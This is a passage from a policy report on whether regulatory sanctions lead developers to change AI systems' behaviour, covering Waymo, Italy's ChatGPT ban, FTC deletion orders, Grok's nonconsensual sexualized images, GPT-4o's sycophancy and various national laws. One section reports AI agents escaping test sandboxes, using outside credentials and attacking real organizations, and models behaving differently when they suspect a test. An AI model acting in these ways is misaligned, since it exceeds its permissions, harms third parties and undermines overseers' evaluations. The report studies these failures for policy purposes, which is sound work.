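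Repeated attempts create the opposite problem. A model with a true rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company submits ten such versions, each tested on new encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A regulator needs to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

Waymo has reported thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At that rate, a large fleet might collect enough encounters in a few weeks of term, even if only some of the buses had stopped to load. But the retraining may have failed, and a model that still passed one stopped bus in 100 would commit about 30 violations in 3,000 encounters with stopped buses, with children nearby.

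The company could first run the new model in the background while the existing software drives, and record what the new model would have done. This tests the model on real streets without putting any child at additional risk. However, it tests only the model's first decision in each scene, because the recording doesn't show how the people around the car would have reacted if the car had moved off.

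## Enforcement against general-purpose AI, and what changed afterwards

Regulators and courts have also acted against companies that run chatbots and image generators. These companies can respond by retraining a model, filtering its outputs, limiting access (who can use a system or what it can reach), giving users a notice, or withdrawing a model or feature. Outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than a driverless car because anyone with an account can type the same request before and after a sanction, but hardly anyone has done this systematically.

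### Italy's halt of ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, responded with an emergency ban under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates the start of the case to March 30. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

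The service returned on April 28. By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, asked Italian users to confirm their age, and given Europeans a form for keeping their data out of training. The age check limited access to the service. The form affected which data later models could be trained on, but it didn't change the current model.

The Garante had also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about real people, which was its only complaint about how the model itself behaved. OpenAI agreed to let people ask for such information to be erased, but it did not correct the errors during its four weeks out of the Italian market. It told the authority that doing so was technically impossible at the time.

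No known test compares ChatGPT's answers about people before and after the halt. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the halt's effect on users. The output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More Italians also turned to tools for getting around internet blocks, so some probably kept using ChatGPT.

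In a decision dated November 2, 2024, a year and a half after the service returned, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* lists further grounds, including the unreported breach, the lack of age verification and OpenAI's failure to run an information campaign the Garante had ordered earlier. The Garante also ordered a six-month campaign across Italian media, but it did not order OpenAI to retrain or delete a model.

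The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which describes it as the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over generative AI. The annulment cancelled both the fine and the media campaign, as Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) notes. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI’s €15m fine and it wasn’t even close*, the judge held on procedural grounds that Italy had no right to decide this cross-border case, and did not clear OpenAI of the alleged violations.

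OpenAI made its main changes while it was shut out of the country and had a clear way to return. The fine came later, so it can't have caused them.

### Models the FTC ordered deleted

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than the Garante by ordering companies to delete models. The best-known orders concern systems narrower than chatbots.

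In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face-recognition software for sale to other businesses, and had misled customers about when the app scanned their faces. The FTC required it to delete photos from closed accounts, face data collected without consent, and the models it had built from users' photos. Everalbum paid no fine, but it had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

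This withdrawal is formally harsher than anything a regulator has imposed on a driving model, but it probably had a modest effect on Everalbum's business. The company had closed the app in August 2020, and it told reporters that the face-recognition model it released that September used none of the app's photos, so it still had a product to sell. A deletion order takes away what a company gained from unlawful data, but the replacement model may recognize and confuse faces in much the same way as the deleted one. Nobody is known to have compared the two.

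The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission.

The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid was more directly about a system's behavior. The agency alleged that face recognition in the pharmacy chain's stores had produced thousands of false matches, leading staff to follow, search or publicly accuse customers. The FTC banned Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for surveillance and ordered it to delete the images and the models built from them. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier. As with many vehicle recalls, the behavior had ended before the order, which mainly kept the company from resuming it.

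### Grok's images in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late 2025, anyone on Musk's social network X could tag Grok under a stranger's photo and ask it to change the person's clothes. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, arrived at just over three million using a broader definition that included men and children.

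The best before-and-after figures come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics. The nonprofit collected 20,000 of Grok's images on X between December 25 and January 1, without filtering for content. About 53% showed people in minimal attire. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%.

X had made at least two changes. After January 9 it let only paying subscribers generate images, which is an access limit. On January 14 it announced "technological measures" to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. These sound like an output filter, though X did not describe how they worked. The share had already fallen by then, so X had probably switched some of them on earlier.

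The paywall could have caused much of the fall in the number of images. Before it, verified users (those with paid accounts) made 22% of the images. If they kept making as many as before and nobody else signed up, there would be 22 images in mid-January for every 100 in December.

| Measures in effect | Images | Share in minimal attire | Images in minimal attire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 53% | 53 |
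| Paywall only | 22 | 53% | About 12 |
| Filter only | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Both | 22 | 10% | About 2 |

On these assumptions, either measure alone would have removed roughly four fifths of the images. The paywall might also explain some of the fall in the share, because paying users may already have been asking for different things. For it to explain the whole fall, the rate among paying users in December would have had to be about 10%, compared with 65% for everyone else. A gap that wide seems unlikely, but AI Forensics did not publish separate rates for the two groups.

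The restrictions covered only part of what Grok could do. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that people could avoid them by using Grok's own website or Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on January 19, and the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The sample shows what Grok would still produce, but not how often it refused. When Euronews tried a request the next day, Grok declined and replied that xAI had installed content blocks. The refusal is some evidence of a block, but a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is weak evidence.

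Nine Reuters reporters ran the closest thing to a repeated test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. With so few requests, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Reuters also had no results from before X's restrictions, so its first figure is a poor baseline. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, which shows that other companies had found a way to make their models refuse.

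### Courts and regulators after January

No authority had fined X or xAI over the images when the share fell in mid-January. France had opened an investigation on January 2, and the European Commission had ordered X on January 8 to keep its internal documents about Grok. On January 12, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Of these measures, only the blocks immediately took users away from xAI. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced the new restrictions, well before anyone had established that the restrictions worked.

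A Dutch court made the most specific demand. On March 26, in a case brought by the nonprofit Offlimits, an Amsterdam judge banned Grok from undressing Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X also may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to make illegal images, and both X and xAI must explain in writing how they have complied. Offlimits (2026) argued that the ban applies worldwide in practice, since Grok doesn't check where the people in the pictures live. The judge accepted that X had made some changes but thought it unclear whether they worked, according to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*.

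The court specified a result and left the method to the company, much as California's DMV did with Waymo's freeway ban. The penalty is €100,000 a day up to a limit of €10 million, so it stops growing after 100 days of noncompliance. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok, about 46 times the Dutch maximum. There is no known public finding on whether xAI has complied.

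Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, published on June 11, 2026, that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper protections. The companies had since added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that they worked, so the commissioner's office declined to treat the complaint as resolved. It recommended that xAI suspend Grok Imagine until it could show that the safeguards were effective. According to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, xAI refused, and the office has no power to compel it. xAI did agree to quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence of effectiveness. If those become public, they could supply the missing measurements.

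A test by WIRED around the same time had mixed results. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED searched hundreds of public Grok links and found dozens of explicit, nonconsensual images and videos. But researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced "undressing" images of real people, and users on Reddit were complaining about the filters. People who still got explicit results often described the scene indirectly, without explicit words. This pattern would be expected if xAI had filtered requests and left the image model largely unchanged, though narrow retraining could leave similar gaps. WIRED's questions also soon led to the removal of the material it had asked about from the site.

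Ofcom's case against X under Britain's Online Safety Act has produced one documented change so far. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been age-restricted. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside that part of the investigation without making a finding. The fix had little to do with Grok's images. Ofcom had still reached no provisional decision on those by October 14, nine months after it started investigating. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* points out that the law doesn't cover image generation by the standalone Grok service, where much of the explicit material was.

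The European Commission's investigation, opened on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, was also unfinished in early December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't leave built-in services out of their risk assessments, and doubts that the EU's new ban on "nudification" tools will achieve much if regulators don't enforce existing laws.

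### A flattering update withdrawn in days

OpenAI acted much faster in 2025, with no regulator involved. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users posted examples over the weekend. On April 27 OpenAI edited the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation), and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

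OpenAI's whole correction took about four days because neither the new instructions (a rule change) nor the restoration of the older release (a withdrawal) required any training. OpenAI also knew which release had caused the trouble and had an acceptable older one to go back to. Waymo's school-bus fix took eight weeks, but its engineers did not find the cause until October.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the model's flattery to a reward it had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because it had no specific test for flattery and the update had done well in trials with users.

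For its next model, GPT-5, OpenAI scored sample answers for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and used the scores as a training signal. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the model's main version, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are OpenAI's own figures, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. They are still better evidence than any driverless-car company has published, because OpenAI named the behavior, described the training and measured the result in actual use.

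Many customers found GPT-5 cold, and within days OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again and promised to make the new model warmer. Public complaints, which had made OpenAI correct the flattery in April, pushed it to partly reverse that correction in August.

### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported attacks on three organizations. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents.

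Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes two failures. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models then discounted signs that the systems around them were real. An access limit, such as cutting off the internet, addresses the first failure but not the second, which retraining might correct.

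Later measurements show a large improvement. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported that month in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. No authority had penalized Anthropic in between. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 3.3%, was already on the market in October when the European Commission's first formal questions became public, so those questions probably had little to do with the improvement.

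Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Suppose, as a worst case, that the model suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios (an invented figure) and always behaved well when it did. Its misconduct rate in the other 10% would then be 31%, not far below that of Mythos 5.

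The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In the summer incidents, the models had been told that nothing around them was real, and this seems to have made them more reckless. A model that suspects a test may therefore act more recklessly than it would with a real company. Outsiders can't tell whether 3.1% is too low or too high without separate rates for scenarios where the model voiced suspicion and scenarios where it didn't.

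Tests by outsiders point in the same direction and have the same weakness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had an incident of its own with Mythos 5 in July and later replayed the scenario with other models. In October, it reported that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in a different test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

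### The planned EU investigations

The European Commission may soon open formal investigations into both companies under the EU's AI Act, which has allowed it to fine developers of general-purpose models since August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the Commission's inquiries in October. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. On December 6, Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

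The Commission wants to know more about the breaches and whether they affected any EU-based organizations, but it may not have jurisdiction over them. The AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the law applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

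Any fine could be substantial, up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. It could also discourage companies from disclosing breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their own, and if they end up worse off than a laboratory that kept quiet, others may keep quiet too. Polinsky and Shavell's discount for self-reported violations would be one way to avoid this.

### What kind of change each case produced

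| Case | Legal pressure at the time of the change | Kind of change | Independent test before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Emergency ban | Withdrawal, then notice to users and access limit | None known of the model |
| Everalbum, 2021 | FTC investigation, then deletion order | Withdrawal, with a replacement already on sale | None known |
| WW, 2022 | FTC deletion order and $1.5 million | Withdrawal | None known |
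| Rite Aid, 2023 | None known when it stopped; later a five-year ban | Withdrawal | None known |
| Grok on X, January 2026 | Investigations and national blocks, no fine | Access limit, probably an output filter | 53% to below 10% in minimal attire |
| Age gates on X, 2026 | Ofcom investigation | Access limit | None known |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | None | Rule change, then withdrawal | None known |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | None known | Retraining | None known; OpenAI reported a fall |
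| Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | No penalty | Not stated, probably includes retraining | Fewer attacks by newer models in a UK replay |

GPT-5 is the only case in which a company publicly described retraining a model against a specific misbehavior, and no authority is known to have asked for it. Legal pressure could still lead to retraining, but most authorities wanted something else, such as a lawful basis for using data. Those that did object to outputs wanted them stopped quickly, and a filter or a paywall takes less time than a new model. Retraining also tends to arrive with the next release, months later, when it is hard to tell what prompted it.

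### Separating a sanction from everything else

Between Reuters' two batches of requests to Grok, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, the European Commission opened its investigation, and Reuters asked the company for comment. Advertisers and users were reading about the scandal throughout. Any of these could have caused the drop in Grok's compliance, if the drop was real. Reuters could not establish whether xAI had changed the model, its policies or nothing.

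A before-and-after comparison is better at showing that a fix failed than that a sanction worked. One explicit image from Grok's website proved that X's January measures had not covered every route, whatever the motive behind them. Showing that a sanction worked requires an estimate of what the company would have done without it.

Researchers sometimes build that estimate from similar cases that the sanction did not affect. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) used this method to study a section of the forum 4chan where people request sexual images. In spring 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets nonconsensual intimate images, and MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake site, shut down. The study predicted how many posts the section would have had without these events, using a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of comparison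 series chosen to track the section's earlier post counts. The section averaged about 3,294 more posts than predicted. In a sample of its posts, 86.1% were requests for synthetic explicit images made without consent.

This suggests that some demand moved to 4chan when the other site closed, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the increase implies. The researchers ranked the section against its comparison group, and it came first out of ten. That is the strongest result possible with ten series, but it would happen by chance one time in ten. A hack had also taken 4chan offline from April 14 to 25, and the vote and the shutdown came too close together for the method to separate their effects.

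The same approach would be awkward for Grok. The obvious comparison group is rival chatbots, but in January they were already refusing the requests that Reuters tried, so their compliance rate could not fall any further. Comparing countries is more promising. Testers could send Grok a fixed set of requests every week from the Netherlands and from several countries where no court had acted, starting before a ruling takes effect. Publicity and new releases would affect all of these places at about the same time. If refusals rose only in the Netherlands, the court order would be the most likely cause. The company would almost certainly have used a filter or an access limit, since retraining a shared model would change its answers everywhere. If refusals rose everywhere, as one would expect if Offlimits is right about the ban's reach, the testers could not tell whether the cause was the order,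 publicity or a new release.

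## Legal powers to order a change in an AI system's behavior

A Dutch judge banned Grok's undressing images in a lawsuit ruling. A regulator needs a law that lets it order a similar change. Britain has passed one for self-driving cars, China has rules for chatbots and other generative AI, and the EU can act against developers of general-purpose models. California and New York mostly require AI developers to publish and report information.

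| Law | Trigger | What the authority can order | Deadline | What it must show | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act | Traffic infraction by a self-driving car | Actions that make similar infractions less likely | Set in each notice | That the car committed the infraction | Maximum left to later regulations; can grow daily if the company ignores a notice |
| EU, AI Act | Breach of a developer's duties, or a systemic risk | Compliance, risk mitigation, market restriction, withdrawal or recall | Set case by case | Serious concern after an evaluation (for mitigation); intent or negligence (for a fine) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
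| China, generative AI rules | Illegal content | Correction, then suspension | "Promptly", or as set in a correction order | No standard specified | Up to RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million), suspension or closure |
| California, SB 53 | Missing or false reports, or breach of the company's own safety framework | No change to a model | 15 days to report an incident, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The violation, in a civil suit | Up to $1 million per violation |

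### Compliance notices in Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the responsible minister the most direct power to order a correction after a traffic violation. If the minister is satisfied that a self-driving car has committed an infraction, they can send a compliance notice to the company responsible for how the car drives. The notice must give reasons and a deadline, and it can require any action the minister considers appropriate to make similar infractions less likely. It can specify the action, such as retraining a model, or only the result the company must achieve.

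Such a power would have helped Austin's school district, which could only mail Waymo a $300 ticket for each violation and ask the company to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding. A British notice can cover many infractions at once, so an authority could treat 19 violations as one fault. It can also require a company to refrain from something, such as driving near schools at certain hours. If the company ignores the notice, the minister can impose a penalty that grows every day, so the total depends on how long the company delays, not on how many cars it has. A penalty for the infraction itself does not grow daily.

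The wording of a notice would matter a great deal. If it demanded no further violations, a large fleet would probably breach it even after a good correction, because the fleet encounters so many buses. A maximum rate of violations would be fairer, but someone would have to count the fleet's encounters with buses. The minister can relax a notice later but can't make it stricter, so if the remedy failed, a new notice would be needed.

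The Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, as Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* notes. Their final report, in January 2022, recommended replacing prosecutions for traffic offences with regulatory sanctions, from warnings to withdrawal of a car's authorization. The commissions wanted a no-blame safety culture in which companies learn from mistakes. Prosecution discourages this, because a company facing a criminal charge has good reason to say as little as possible about what went wrong.

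Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the person in the driver's seat generally commits no offence because of how the car drives itself, but a company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withhold it. Deterrence theory recommends this kind of separate, heavier penalty for concealment. Before suspending or withdrawing an authorization, the minister must normally notify the company and consider its response.

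These powers have no track record, and no company is known to have received a compliance notice. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government aims to implement it fully in 2027, according to Carrilho, a writer for Net Zero Compare.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. *Article 93* of the AI Act, in the Commission's online edition, lists the measures the Commission can request. It can ask a developer to meet its duties under two earlier articles, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can also ask the developer to mitigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

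Mitigation is the measure most likely to change how a model behaves, but the Commission can use it only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. That might cover a model that helps people build biological weapons, but probably not a chatbot that invents facts about private individuals, as the Italian authority complained ChatGPT did.

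The Act calls these measures requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The 3% limit exceeds the fixed €15 million limit once a company's yearly turnover passes €500 million, so the percentage sets the maximum fine for the largest developers. The article also mentions periodic penalty payments but gives no rate, so it is unclear whether a fine could grow with each day of delay, as it can in Britain.

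The Commission has unusually strong powers to find out whether a model has changed. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Under its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the model's weights (its learned parameters), source code and any access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity. This would help keep test questions secret, so the developer couldn't train the model on them before the next test, but it wouldn't stop the model from recognizing that it was being tested.

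Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can keep a model off the market in an urgent case if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. A fine takes longer because the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and developers may replace a model several times in that period.

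A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, they become binding and the case ends. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments or the measures don't work. This resembles a recall followed by a recall query, and it leaves the choice of method largely to the developer. There is no known order under Article 93 so far.

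### China's retraining clause

In April 2023, China's internet regulator proposed ordering AI companies to retrain models that produced prohibited content. The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), would have required a company to filter such content and, within three months, prevent a repeat "through such methods as optimization training", meaning further training of the existing model.

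The law firm Han Kun (2023) objected that companies would find it hard to trace where the content came from and to retrain a model so that it would not recur. The final rules took effect that August without the three-month deadline. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), companies must promptly stop generating illegal content, correct the problem with "measures such as model optimization training", and report it to the authorities. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key takeaways from China's finalized generative artificial intelligence measures* (2023) lists the three-month requirement among those the regulator removed. The regulator did remove the deadline, but the final text still names further training as an example of what a company can do.

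The rules rely on other laws for most penalties, and amendments to one of these, China's Cybersecurity Law, raised penalties in January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) lists fines of RMB 50,000 to 500,000 for failing to stop, delete or report illegal content, up to RMB 2 million if the company refuses to correct the problem, and up to RMB 10 million for the most serious consequences. The law firm expects only operators of critical infrastructure to face the highest fines in practice. Suspension is probably a more serious threat to a large developer than these fines. Authorities can reduce a penalty if a company confesses to a violation they didn't know about, much as Polinsky and Shavell recommended.

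A national standard in effect since November 2025 is more specific about retraining. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). When monitoring finds a safety problem in a running service, the company must promptly address it and improve the model through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other methods. At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must also be free of 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert the state and breaches of privacy.

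The 90% applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't reach it by adding an output filter. To catch a model that refuses everything, the standard's suggested tests include at least 500 questions the model should answer as well as at least 500 it should refuse, and the company updates both sets every month.

CSET considers it unclear how far authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers. China formally classes the standard as recommended. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it, and all three develop models it covers.

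Enforcement in China seems to have focused more on content than on models. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports a campaign in which authorities removed 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts. Beijing's regulators told platforms to upgrade their review systems, and chatbot companies, including those behind Doubao and Qwen, tightened their review of training data and outputs. Better training data may change later models, but Xinhua does not report that any company retrained a model to correct a particular fault. No known test compares a Chinese chatbot before and after a correction order.

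### Reporting laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists their main duties as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assessing those risks and reporting critical safety incidents. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), an incident report must include the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description of it and a statement of whether it involved internal use of a model. Unlike a carmaker filing a recall, the developer doesn't have to describe a remedy.

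China's rules don't apply to systems that a company hasn't offered to the public, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers break-ins during testing. California can at least learn about some failures before a model reaches customers.

California's law allows monetary penalties but not orders to correct a model. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces the penalty section, under which only the state's attorney general can sue. A developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own published framework. If the framework includes a promise to retrain a model that fails a certain test, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. But this gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during debate on the bill, according to a California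 State Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Hochul's office said at the signing that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, like the other two, would leave stronger state laws in force. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended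 actions their models take against third parties. Blocking a model is closer to a permit suspension than to a British compliance notice. It would give a developer a strong reason to correct a fault, but the government would still have to decide what counts as a correction.

### Whether to order retraining by name

The argument for ordering retraining is that a filter leaves the model's learned behavior in place, so the behavior can return wherever the filter doesn't apply. When X restricted Grok's images on the social network, people could still make explicit images on Grok's own website. If xAI had trained the image model not to produce them, the correction would have applied to every product that used the model.

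The usual view is that a regulator should set the required result and let the developer, who knows the system better, choose the method. An order to retrain, for example, would have been the wrong remedy for Pony.ai's rounding error. Retraining can also fall short. When Anthropic trained a model on thousands of nearly identical scenarios, most of the misbehavior remained. After a result like that, a company that had been ordered to retrain could say it had done what the regulator asked.

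A fixed deadline can also encourage rushed training. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but GPT-5, which it had trained against flattery, came out more than three months later. A strict three-month limit might have pushed OpenAI to train quickly on the examples users had complained about, which is the kind of training least likely to carry over to new situations. The Chinese draft did at least order the steps sensibly, with a filter first and training later.

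Both sides tend to overlook where the regulator measures the result. In a hypothetical example, a model gives a banned answer to 10% of risky requests. The developer can add a filter that catches 95% of those answers, retrain the model to give them only 1% of the time, or do both. The example assumes that the filter works equally well on the retrained model.

| Correction | Banned answers in the developer's own service | Banned answers from a copy without the filter |
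|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Filter only | 0.5% | 10% |
| Retraining only | 1% | 1% |
| Both | 0.05% | 1% |

The filter works better than retraining for people who use the developer's own service, but only retraining helps those with a copy that lacks the filter. A regulator can therefore set a limit for the service, for the model without its filter, or for both, without having to prescribe a method. The Chinese standard's 90% requirement doesn't prescribe one, although another clause in the standard names fine-tuning.

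Whether a regulator should judge a system with or without its filter depends mainly on who can remove the filter. Passengers can't remove the onboard layer that checks a Waymo car's path, so a regulator could reasonably judge the car as a whole. It would want results for the unfiltered driving model mainly to see what would happen if the layer failed. For a model that anyone can download, the regulator should judge the unfiltered results, because users can remove the filter themselves.

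### Specific rules and vague ones

Four features of driverless fleets make it fairly easy for regulators to enforce traffic law against software. General-purpose AI shares some of them, depending on how people access the model. A chatbot usually runs on its developer's computers. An agent may use the developer's model but act through a customer's accounts and tools. Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone run the model on their own machines.

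| | Driverless fleet | Chatbot run by its developer | Agent run by a customer | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rules specific? | Mostly | Some are | Some, but the customer's permissions matter | Same as for other uses |
| Can anyone count encounters? | Yes, from the cars' logs | Yes, for requests that are easy to classify | Often only with the customer's logs | Not across all copies |
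| Can an authority close off risky situations? | Yes, by road, area or hour | Partly, by country, age or feature | Yes, by limiting tools and access | Hardly, after release |
| Does the developer control every copy? | Yes | Yes | It controls the model, not the setup | No |

It is easy to check whether a car passed a school bus's extended stop arm. Some rules for chatbots are nearly as clear, such as the Dutch ban on digitally undressing people without their consent, although a chatbot can't easily check consent. Others are much vaguer. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes rules, in force since July, that forbid companion chatbots from "excessively catering to users". GPT-4o's flattery might have broken that rule if it had applied to general assistants, but two reasonable testers could disagree about a single reply.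 To measure whether a correction had worked, a regulator would need a scoring guide and several raters.

Whether an AI agent's action is illegal can depend on what the customer has allowed. Logging into a company's server is routine with the owner's permission but may be a crime without it. The model may have no reliable way to check whether it has permission, as in the security tests where Anthropic's models had been told that real systems were simulated.

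### Counting encounters when users look for gaps

Regulators can test chatbots faster and more safely than cars. A regulator that wants about 3,000 encounters without a failure can send a chatbot 3,000 requests in an afternoon without endangering children, then repeat them after the correction and compare the results. With cars, it would have to wait for thousands of encounters with school buses loading children or rely on simulation.

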